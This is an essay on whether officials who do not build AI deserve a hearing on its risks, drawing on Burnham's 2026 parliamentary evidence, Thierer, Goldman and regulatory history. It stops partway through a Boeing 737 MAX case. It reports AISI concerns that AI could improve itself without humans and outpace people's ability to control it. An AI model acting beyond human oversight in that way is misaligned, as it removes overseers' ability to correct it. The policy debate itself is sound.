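# The objection that officials who warn about AI risk do not build AI, and its effect on policy, investment and public trust

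## What governments warn about and what their critics object to

Since 2023, ministers, heads of government and state bodies in Britain and several other countries have officially warned the public that artificial intelligence could cause serious harm. A common reply is that these officials do not build AI, so their views on its dangers deserve little weight, and that they offer fear in place of progress. People also disagree about whether the warnings change policy, whether they put investors off AI startups, and whether they raise or lower public trust in the technology.

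Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave one such warning on 30 November 2026 while giving evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of House of Commons select committees. Three days earlier, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and officials had taken some of its services offline. The MP Liam Byrne asked Burnham about companies that were beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". Burnham replied that the day should mark the start of "a new conversation about AI". He told the MPs that AI had reached a point where it "could tip into a technology that creates significant harm", ABC News reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

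Burnham quoted the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests the most capable AI models, rather than presenting this as his own technical judgement. He read out two passages from a letter of theirs that had arrived the day before, and both are in the official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). In the first, the directors reported that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, and whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they concluded that they believed AI could, if nothing changes, gain new abilities more quickly than people learn to supervise and control it, "with potentially significant consequences for harm". They stressed that they "remain highly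 uncertain" about this.

The directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, thus hedged both claims equally strongly in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham expressed less doubt when he added, between the two quotations, that the prospect of AI building AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), attributed this phrase to the letter. In the official transcript, and in the one that Byrne (2026) published as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the quotation from the letter ends before that phrase. This small error matters to any argument about who is qualified to warn, because it presented a politician's comment as a finding by technical staff.

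Some of the letter's support is quantitative. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reported AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. (Researchers usually measure length by the time a skilled person would need.) By February 2026, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Doubling every eight months multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year, while doubling every five months multiplies it by more than 5. These figures are evidence for the directors' conclusion about the speed of capabilities, but only for cyber tasks. The directors had much less to measure for the other half of their conclusion, about the ability to keep control. The Straits Times quoted them as saying there is "no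 reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, which does not establish that the techniques will fail.

Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He gave no totals. Reports can also rise because victims have learned to look for AI, so the figure is weaker evidence than it seems. He told MPs of the attack on the benefits department, "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". The Prime Minister's Office was more careful in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), writing that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools but that investigations were continuing.

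He then set out four principles:

- Control at every level: AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Transparency: developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent verification: outside experts check whether developers are managing the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
- "AI for good": governments seek the greatest benefit while closing down the risks, and developers keep powerful models away from bad actors.

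The fourth fits Burnham's stated purpose. He said he did not want to alarm anybody or suggest "that all is doom", and that AI "needs to be preserved as a force for good", citing health research and productivity. Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he would also chair a new Cabinet committee to unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely.

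### Frontier AI, recursive self-improvement and framing

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it refers to change as the technology improves. When the British government wrote its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, the standard example was OpenAI's GPT-4. Companies build such a model in two phases. In pre-training, the model processes millions or billions of text documents and learns to predict each next word. In fine-tuning, developers train it further to make it more useful. Nobody specifies in advance everything the finished model will be able to do, so developers and governments find out partly by testing. British officials conceded in the paper that the abilities of these models "may be greater than we have been able to assess".

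In their letter, the directors raised recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on the day of Burnham's evidence, distinguishes this from the partial automation already under way. AI systems at the leading companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This partial automation creates a feedback loop, since more capable AI can do more research, which can produce more capable AI. Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case of this loop. The institute worries that a faster loop could leave too little time to measure what a new model can do and to test safeguards before the next one arrives. It also acknowledges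 that progress could slow down.

Builders, the people who develop AI systems or run companies that do, describe the process in much the same way. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet" and that it is not inevitable, though it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. The British institute and at least one leading builder therefore agree that the process is possible and worth preparing for. How far it will go remains an open question. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, gathered experts to discuss it in July 2025, and the center's *When AI Builds AI* records both consensus and disagreement among them.

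*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the best outside review of the loop so far, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team reviewed internal performance data, computing records and staff surveys at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that the team found most informative, a point Byrne put to Burnham at the hearing. These results support the directors' statement that AI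 is accelerating development, but they do not show that development is about to proceed without people.

Framing means presenting a subject so that one aspect of it, such as risk or opportunity, stands out, and it can be done without saying anything false. When Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, appeared before the same committee in April 2025, he admitted the risks of AI but stressed the "huge opportunities" (Dunton, 2025, *PM acknowledges 'risks' with increased use of AI in government*). Twenty months later, Burnham mentioned the opportunities but stressed the risks. The comparison is imperfect because Starmer was discussing the use of AI in government offices, while Burnham was discussing the most advanced models. But although both men told the committee that AI brings risks and benefits, a listener could easily have come away from the two sessions with opposite impressions.

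### Official warnings from 2023 to 2026

Burnham's statement followed three years of warnings, many of them British. In November 2023 Rishi Sunak's government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and that year it also founded AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. The 30 nations at the summit agreed to support an international scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. DSIT, the British science and technology department, told Parliament that an interim version appeared in May 2024 for a second summit in Seoul, and the full report shortly before a third in Paris in February 2025. At the Paris summit, US Vice-President JD Vance argued for opportunity over caution.

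The content of the warnings shifted around then. In a 2025 letter about the institute, the Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the international report, whose lead author was the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and said risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Kyle conceded that nobody yet knew the full extent of such risks. AISI then published its test results in its first Frontier AI Trends Report. In *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the report put "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the subject. That reads like an answer to an accusation of scaremongering, though Narayan may not have had one in mind.

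By spring 2026 the warnings had become more specific. On 16 April, ministers wrote to businesses about AI models that could find weak cyber defences at unprecedented speed, according to *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026), by the trade association techUK. AISI had just found Anthropic's Mythos substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model it had tested before.

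Shortly before Andy Burnham became UK prime minister in July 2026, the journalist Rowland Manthorpe found in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that Burnham and his team did not treat AI as a priority in itself, but this changed within months. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged AI's "risks to national security" in the Commons under questioning that followed a warning from a safety researcher at Anthropic. In September he promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda.

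In September, a group of heads of state also issued a joint warning, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Mark Brakel (2026) responded to it in *We must pressure AI companies* for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. There was also a public quarrel that month over warnings from leading AI builders. The British government had not settled on new rules by 23 September, when Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

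### The objection and two others it resembles

Some critics argue that officials' warnings about AI deserve little weight because those officials do not build the technology. In their view, people who build AI learn things they could not learn from reports, such as which failures are common, which fears prove unfounded, and how much of what an impressive demonstration shows also works in real use. They argue that someone without that experience will tend to mistake the dramatic for the likely. This objection is about how far to trust a source, so a person can hold it without any view on whether AI is dangerous.

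The objection is about who gives the warning, which separates it from the claim that the warning is false. A critic who thought AISI had mismeasured the doubling time of cyber tasks could rerun the tests, and the result would not depend on Burnham's career or on who had raised the alarm. A warning can also be true when the person giving it doesn't know why, and a critic who discounts a minister's warning might accept the same warning from an engineer.

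A critic who complains of selfish motives accepts that the speaker may understand AI perfectly well, but suspects a politician of wanting votes and attention, or a company of wanting regulatory capture. Regulatory capture is when firms bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. Speakers who can answer the complaint about inexperience are often more vulnerable to this one, because the people with the most experience of building frontier AI usually also have the most money at stake in how governments treat it. Burnham, for example, told Byrne that his intervention had grown partly out of conversations with the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that "even they are becoming worried". Those conversations partly answer the complaint that he does not know the technology, but they also give critics more reason to question his motives.

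Three published criticisms of Burnham's approach do not depend on whether he has ever built an AI system. Two days after the hearing, Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubted that his timetable would hold. In July, well before the warning, UnHerd (2026), a British opinion site, had complained that his advisers had nothing positive to say about the country's technology sector, an objection to framing. President Donald Trump rejects the remedy, and wrote in a September post quoted by ABC News that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

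Critics who say officials offer fear in place of progress are questioning the effects of the warnings as well as the officials' credentials. They and the officials dispute whether stressing risk changes what governments do or only what they say, and whether warnings, or the rules that sometimes follow them, drive money away from AI startups. The effect on public trust is harder to predict, since a warning might frighten people off AI or reassure them that somebody is watching it. Burnham is counting on reassurance. He told the committee that the public "need to have confidence that AI can be a force for good ...".

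## The case against warnings from people who do not build

Somebody who complains that officials warning about AI have never built any may be making one of four arguments. People often run them together, sometimes in a single speech, but they start from different premises:

- Knowledge: To judge how dangerous AI is, a person needs to know what it can do now and what it may soon be able to do. People learn this by working in the industry, and officials have not. So their judgement adds little to what builders already think.
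- Incentives: Voters punish officials for harm they can see, and almost never for benefits that failed to arrive. Officials therefore tend to warn whether or not the danger is real. So a warning from them is weak evidence of danger.
- Influence: Whoever builds AI decides how it develops. A country that builds none can restrict it at home, but the rest of the world will carry on. So its leaders would do better to build than to warn.
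- Usefulness: A warning does good only if someone can act on it. Without a remedy it just frightens people, possibly including those who would have paid to make AI safer. So it does more harm than silence.

If the official had spent ten years as an engineer at a leading AI company, the argument from knowledge would lose most of its force. The other three arguments would be about as strong as before, because they concern the official's job, country and message. Much of what sounds like a complaint about credentials is therefore about these other things, and a government could not answer that part by hiring engineers.

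### Knowledge

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023 that he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries", because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible", according to Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*. He added, "There's no one in the government who could get it right."

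Hetzner (2023) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that Schmidt, in the same interview, asked how to "put guardrails on the worst behaviors" and how countries could agree on what those were, so he was not denying the danger. He feared that governments would write rules too early and make them too restrictive, and he preferred an agreement among the main companies not to race to the bottom. His remark was about who should write the rules. Critics who apply it to warnings are stretching it, because drafting a rule that works takes more detailed knowledge of the technology than noticing that something might go badly wrong.

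He has also said things that seem to conflict with this view. In 2021 he published a book with Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, on the dangers of unregulated AI. He discussed it in GZERO Media's *We have to control AI before it controls us*, saying that the only solution they could propose was to get "people beyond computer scientists in a room". His precedent was nuclear deterrence, which physicists worked out with historians, economists and other social scientists. Separately, according to MIT Sloan, he wondered how anyone would get chief executives who are "driven by revenue" to agree on anything. Perhaps he thinks that engineers know what is possible and that other people should help decide what is acceptable. But his doubts about executives are hard to reconcile with letting their companies set the boundaries. Others in the industry disagreed with him at the time. Semafor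 reported that in the same month Google's current chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wanted governments to develop policies that anticipate harms.

The argument is strongest against an engineer in government when it is about access rather than skill. A ministry can hire people who know how to design a test or read a technical report critically. But an engineer who leaves an AI company for a ministry can no longer see the company's unreleased models or its internal records of what went wrong, and the field moves so fast that old knowledge soon goes out of date. Skilled outsiders also face limits on access, as METR's reviewers did at Anthropic. An argument about access therefore applies to almost everyone outside a handful of companies, including most people who build AI for a living.

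Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a more general version of the objection in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he appealed to the economist Friedrich Hayek's "knowledge problem". Hayek argued that a central planner cannot run an economy well because the facts about what people want and what things cost are scattered among millions of buyers and sellers, and prices combine those facts better than any ministry could. In Andreessen's words, "all actual information is on the edges" and the centre, which on this view includes a minister who warns about AI, "knows nothing".

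Hayek's argument applies better to products than to dangers. Buyers and sellers soon find out whether a chatbot is worth its price, because one of them loses money if it is not. If the chatbot helps a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital had no part in the sale, and the price did not reflect its risk. The argument also counts against Schmidt's proposal, because a few large companies agreeing on boundaries for everyone would also be deciding centrally, and Andreessen names cartels among his enemies. Andreessen also quotes the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that science is "the belief in the ignorance of experts", which gives little support to deferring to builders because of their expertise.

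### Permissionless innovation

A deeper reason to distrust early warnings is that perhaps nobody, including builders, can know a technology's dangers until people have tried it. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, made this idea part of a general theory of technology policy in *Permissionless Innovation* (Thierer, 2016; first published in 2014).

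He starts by asking whether inventors must get officials' approval before they release something new, which he calls the permission question. Under the precautionary principle, as he defines it, they must wait until they can prove that it will cause no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they may go ahead by default, and anyone who wants to stop them must make "a compelling case" that serious harm will follow. Society deals with any other problems when they appear. Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017) compares permissionless innovation to setting policy closer to a green light than a red one.

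Thierer credited this freedom with the success of the internet, and complained that internet pundits who praised it online ignored it in other fields. He wanted to extend it to drones, driverless cars, robots and medical devices. His examples of the alternative include the taxi commissions that tried to stop Uber and Lyft, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in 2013 ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test.

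Much of Thierer's case is about growth and prices, but the part that bears on warnings is about learning. Designers cannot foresee every way in which a new machine will fail, so they discover what to fix by using it. If officials demand proof of safety before anyone may use the machine, they prevent the trial and error that would have produced the proof. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer says that a strict precautionary rule would have banned the first planes, trains and cars, which "were all pretty damn risky" and became safer only because people learned from failures. In *Why Innovation Matters and How to Get More of It* (2022), he blamed precaution for stunting this kind of learning in energy and transport. If he is right, excessive fear delays safety as well as progress, because people learn how to make machines safe by building them.

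Learning from failure works when a failure is small enough to survive and engineers have time to fix its cause before the next one. Plane crashes were terrible, but they met both conditions. Recursive self-improvement worries the AI Security Institute because it might not leave engineers that time. The institute and Thierer could therefore agree about aircraft and still disagree about frontier AI.

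Thierer calls his view "not an absolutist position" and accepts that "a dose of precautionary policy" may sometimes be necessary, after a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits. But he gives two different standards of evidence for restricting a technology. The first is a compelling case that it will bring serious harm, which can rest on tests and forecasts. The second is "clear evidence of actual, not merely hypothesized, harm", which nobody can supply for a harm that has not happened yet. An official who warns that people may lose control of AI might meet the first standard, but could meet the second only when it was too late for a warning.

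His definition of the alternative is also severe. In a white paper summarised in Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir complain that some policymakers treat precaution as "tantamount to luddism". They describe the precautionary principle as acting on possible harms without waiting for full certainty, which is much milder than demanding proof that there will be no harm. Burnham's four principles fit the milder description, since none requires companies to prove a model harmless before releasing it.

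Thierer puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology, regardless of whether they build it. Meeting that burden takes evidence, so a minister with good test results could do it where an engineer with only a hunch could not.

### Incentives

Andreessen comes close to this argument without stating it. He writes that experts play God "with total insulation from the consequences" and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He even calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He does not explain why officials would want to slow something that saves lives.

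The usual explanation comes from drug approval. If an official approves a drug that kills people, their families, the press and the legislature all know whom to blame. If the official delays a drug that would have saved as many people, those people die of their disease, and their families may never hear that the drug existed. Officials are therefore insulated only from the consequences of too much caution. The Reason article cites dying cancer patients who had to wait for the FDA's permission to try new drugs, and argues that the same timidity "permeates all of government".

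An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a technology will do either a certain amount of good or an equal amount of harm. The public gains on average from allowing it if the chance of harm is below 50%. But an official who would get ten times as much blame for the harm as credit for the good can expect more blame than credit once the chance of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. So the official will block every such technology with a chance of harm between 9% and 50%, although the public would gain on average from allowing it.

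The people who lose from such a decision are also badly placed to complain. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2% of the value it produces, and the rest goes to everyone else. Andreessen takes this as proof of how generous markets are, but it would also mean that a company lobbying against a restriction is defending a small part of the value at stake, while most of the losers do not know they have lost anything.

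Officials risk less by issuing a warning than by imposing a ban, which makes the problem worse. An official who warned looks wise if the danger turns out to be real, and most people forget the warning if it does not. Suppose officials would issue a warning in 90% of cases where the danger was real and in 80% of cases where it was not. Someone who had put the chance of danger at 10% should then raise it only to about 11% on hearing the warning. Marc Hyden makes a looser argument of this type in *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes precautionary regulation of technology. He compares fears about AI to the supposed Mayan prophecy that the world would end in 2012. The comparison is weak, since a misreading of the Mayan calendar is poor evidence of how often governments raise false alarms about technology.

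The argument from incentives would apply even if the official were an engineer, because an engineer in the same post would face the same blame. It also applies to conscientious officials, because they too will hear from the victims of harm far more often than from people who missed out on a benefit.

However, officials also have reasons to promise growth, and they often do. Keir Starmer stressed the opportunities when he held Burnham's office. French President Emmanuel Macron and JD Vance, who also held office and were not engineers, both argued for less caution. Holding office therefore does not by itself explain Burnham's warning. The 80% in the example is probably much too high for AI, and a lower figure would make an official's warning more informative.

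### Influence

Macron made his best-known remark on AI regulation in Toulouse on 11 December 2023, three days after negotiators reached a deal on the European Union's AI Act. He said that Europe could choose to regulate faster and more strictly than its main competitors, but that this was not a good idea. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) quotes his warning that the EU could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent", while Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder innovation* translates this as "will no longer produce or invent". The future tense fits better with his worry about competitors, because it predicts that strict rules will drive away what Europe has, whereas the present tense is a complaint that Europe already has little to regulate.

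Macron was not against all rules. Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023) reported that a month earlier he had told a start-up event that regulation should be "controlled, not punitive", and that the new law should cover the uses of AI, not the technologies themselves. By February 2025, when he hosted the AI summit in Paris, he was advertising France as a place to build. His speech, published on the government website Vie publique, mentions 35 available sites and a power supply that is more than 75% nuclear, with a surplus that France had been exporting and could use for data centres.

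At the same summit, Vance argued from the opposite position, as vice-president of the country that leads in AI. In Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he offers other countries partnership and invites them to copy America's light regulation. He said that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had burdened small companies with endless legal costs, and that some had blocked European users. Those companies carried on elsewhere, and Europeans lost the service. A columnist for The Free Press drew the contrast more sharply, writing that Europe leads in regulating AI but "lacks an actual AI industry".

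But Vance also said he was troubled by reports that foreign governments might be "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". He would probably not have objected if those governments had no influence. Foreign companies want to sell in a country with many customers, which gives that country some influence over the products they offer. It has much less influence over what they do in their own laboratories, where recursive self-improvement would take place. So the argument from influence is strongest on recursive self-improvement, the danger that worried AISI's directors most.

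Some founders have reasoned the same way about companies. According to AFP's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), OpenAI's early backers, including Elon Musk, feared that Google would end up in charge of AI and did not trust it with the technology. They started OpenAI as a rival.

If a country has no AI companies, a prime minister who trained as an engineer would have no more leverage over AI companies elsewhere than one who trained as a lawyer. A US president has a great deal of leverage, whether or not they understand how the models work. A lack of leverage does not make a warning false. It may be a reason to give one, because a country that cannot influence the companies can still try to persuade the countries that can. Burnham hopes to do roughly this through the G20.

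### Usefulness

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, turned this into an argument about safety in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Reasoning Models, Robotics, and Refuting the "AI Bubble" Narrative* (2026), a January episode of the podcast No Priors. TechSpot quoted him as saying that "very well-respected people" had done a lot of damage with a "doomer narrative" that did not help the industry, society or governments. He said that when 90% of the messaging is pessimistic, a figure he presumably did not mean literally, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer".

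He reasons that safety costs money, so pessimism that drives investors away leaves AI more dangerous and helps bring about what the pessimists fear. This assumes that pessimism does put investors off, and that the money they withhold would have made AI safer. The second assumption is doubtful. Investors mostly pay for what they expect to sell, and while some of that makes AI more reliable, much of it makes AI more powerful. If they pulled out, work on safety might suffer, but the dangers might also arrive more slowly.

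Huang was talking about companies, not officials. He said that they should not ask governments for more regulation and that the intentions of those who did were "deeply conflicted". TechSpot took this as a reference to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Nvidia has interests too, since it sells the hardware the industry runs on. Huang conceded that it was "too simplistic" to dismiss either the optimists or the pessimists entirely. He could make his complaint about Amodei, who runs one of the leading AI companies, so the argument from usefulness has little to do with whether the speaker builds. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar complaint about AI companies in October, as the title *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) indicates.

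Vance made the same point in Paris, where he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building reliable power plants and chip factories. He had opened by saying he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and he argued that restricting the technology now would paralyse it and unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He also complained of regulatory capture, saying that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, governments should ask whom the rules would benefit.

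Vance conceded near the end of his speech that his argument did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", so he was arguing about priorities. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute praised the speech as a vision of permissionless innovation and called the Biden administration's approach "fundamentally fear-based", but left out the concession.

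Vance also gave a warning of his own in the speech. He told the summit that authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to keep them from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people" and to protect American AI and chips from theft. On jobs, he said that AI would never replace human beings and that industry leaders who talked about such fears "really miss the point". Someone who believed that only builders can judge what AI will do could not have said this. Vance was willing to hear warnings from politicians and reject warnings from engineers, depending on the subject.

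By this standard Burnham does better than his critics might expect, because he proposed remedies along with his warning. A critic could fairly reply that his first principle, "control at every level", is a goal and not a method. But AISI's directors have doubts about current safety techniques, so a method for the most serious danger may not exist yet. Requiring officials to have a remedy before they speak would prevent them from asking anyone to look for one.

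Some investors worry less about warnings about AI than about the laws that may follow them. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups. In November 2026, after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterms, Donald Trump Jr. told Axios that investors had underestimated the backlash against AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash*). If he was right, investors were less easily frightened than Huang supposed in January.

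## The case for heeding officials who do not build

Defenders of official warnings can argue that a warning from someone who does not build AI may still be informative, or that officials have a job that builders cannot do for them. Neither argument requires showing that ministers understand AI as well as engineers do. Either could hold for a given official even if the other fails.

### How a listener can judge a speaker

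Few people can check claims about frontier AI, so most have to consider who is making them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how people in that position can reasonably decide whom to believe. In one of his examples, a driver sits in a parked car with eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses that reason on opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. The objection in effect claims that officials, like this speaker, cannot see what they are describing.

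Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two supposed experts:

- the arguments each one gives, and how well each answers the other
- whether other experts agree
- what other experts think of the speaker, including credentials such as degrees and work experience
- the speaker's interests and biases
- the speaker's track record

This gives the objection some support, since years of work at an AI company are a credential that most ministers lack. But a listener who stops there has used only part of the evidence. A critic who answers a warning by describing the speaker's career has also left the warning's argument standing. Goldman would count that slightly against the critic, because he thinks a novice can learn something from watching one side rebut every point while the other rebuts none. (He adds that polished debaters can fake this.)

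He thinks track records may be the best evidence. Ordinary people cannot work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. AI builders have an impressive track record of making systems work, because they have repeatedly made machines do what outsiders thought impossible. Whether people who are good at that are also good at predicting harm is an empirical question. Nobody has a record of predicting when people will lose control of AI, because it has not happened. AISI could build a record of forecasting cyberattacks, where events can test a forecast within months.

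Goldman's analysis of agreement is the part that bears most directly on politicians. Suppose a builder believes that AI is dangerous, and an official comes to believe it too. Someone who already knows the builder's view should become more worried on hearing the official's only if this ratio is above 1:

(chance that the official agrees when the builder is right) ÷ (chance that the official agrees when the builder is wrong)

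An official who repeats whatever the builder says has a ratio of 1. So does an official who repeats 40% of the builder's true warnings and 40% of the false ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector", whose opinion adds nothing to the original, however reliable the original is.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that builders would warn in 60% of cases where the danger was real and 20% of cases where it was not. A listener who had put the chance of danger at 10% should raise it to 25% on hearing their warning. If a minister then repeats the warning, the estimate should stay at 25%. Suppose a team of testers would agree with 80% of correct warnings and 40% of mistaken ones. If they agree with this one, the estimate should rise to 40%.

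Many prominent warnings from non-builders add little by this standard. On 17 September 2026 King Charles told AI executives at a summit in Scotland that the creators of these technologies were "now increasingly warning" that AI risked "developing darker capacities" (Stan, *We will not lose control of our destiny*, 2026). He was passing on what builders had said, so anyone who had already heard them learned nothing new about the danger. Burnham's evidence to MPs in November added more because he passed on the conclusions of AISI, which runs its own tests, though his own opinion added almost nothing to them.

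Goldman points out that people who work in one field often share influences, so agreement among a thousand AI engineers may amount to far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, describes two broad ways of choosing between experts who disagree: assessing the issue oneself or assessing the experts. Most citizens have little hope of assessing the issue themselves. Goldman assumes that his novices lack the time, money or ability to become experts before they have to decide. A government has more options, because it can hire specialists to supply the expertise its prime minister lacks.

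### Harm to people outside the company

Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. These were economic analyses, so they concern value for money more than safety, and companies may have chosen to sponsor research on their better drugs. Even so, the gap is large enough that a sensible reader would want to know who paid for a report.

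Even a company that estimated every risk correctly might take too many risks, because it keeps the profit from a product while other people suffer part of the damage. Somebody outside the company therefore has to weigh that damage.

Defenders of this argument rarely mention that it holds only if the share of the harm a company pays for is smaller than the share of the benefit it keeps. If innovators keep about 2% of the value they create, as Nordhaus estimates in work that Andreessen cites, then a company that had to pay for a tenth of the harm it caused would be too cautious from the public's point of view. It would take too much risk only if it paid for less than 2%.

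There are at least two situations in which an AI company might pay less than that. The victims of an AI-assisted crime may never find out which model the criminals used, in which case the developer pays nothing. The company's share of the harm may also exceed what the company is worth. A firm worth $1 trillion could not pay its 2% share of any harm above $50 trillion, even if a court took everything it had. The argument is therefore strong for untraceable misuse and for catastrophes, and weak for ordinary faults that customers notice and sue over. Official warnings about AI are mostly about misuse and catastrophe.

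### Whose decision it is

Engineers might one day establish that a model had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of curing a major disease. They could not determine from engineering alone whether a country should take that gamble. In a democracy, that decision belongs to people whom voters can remove from office. Voters cannot judge the decision unless somebody tells them about the risk, so on this view warning the public is part of an official's job.

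Burnham made the argument in his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, on 22 September 2026. He said that decisions about AI were "too important to be left to chance" and that "elected governments who serve working people" must take them, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. City AM paraphrased this in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (Koopman, 2026) as a demand that governments, not technology companies, decide, which is slightly stronger than what he said. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on common principles through the G20 and then put them into practice at home.

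Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects" what he called a "globalist scheme of control" for AI, and would encourage the technology instead of reining it in. Trump also leads an elected government, so the argument from democratic duty supports a government's right to decide about AI but gives no reason to expect that it will choose caution. A president could fulfill that duty by listening to every warning and still go ahead.

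The objection is also harder to defend given where companies build AI. American and Chinese companies lead the field, but British voters elect neither government, and China's does not face competitive elections. In 2026 remarks published by the UN, the Secretary-General similarly complained that a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent, while most nations "have had no say". A public warning gives those nations less influence than a vote would, but more than they would otherwise have.

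Officials can have a duty to decide and still be wrong about the risks. If anything, the duty makes their ignorance less excusable, because a minister who claims the right to decide which risks the public should run has to find out what those risks are.

### Regulators and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments already oversee industries whose products they do not make. In 1960 an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the pharmacologist who reviewed the application, kept asking for better evidence of safety, and the company still had no approval when doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects late in 1961. Kelsey did not work for a drug company, but she knew enough pharmacology to see what was missing from the application. Her example supports heeding outsiders who have relevant skills, but it offers little support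 for heeding a minister who has no skilled staff.

Aviation is a harder case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines in the United States can fly it, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, some employees, known as authorised representatives, confirm on the FAA's behalf that designs meet its rules, while Boeing still pays them.

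In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could move a surface on the tail to push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down when the aircraft was flying normally.

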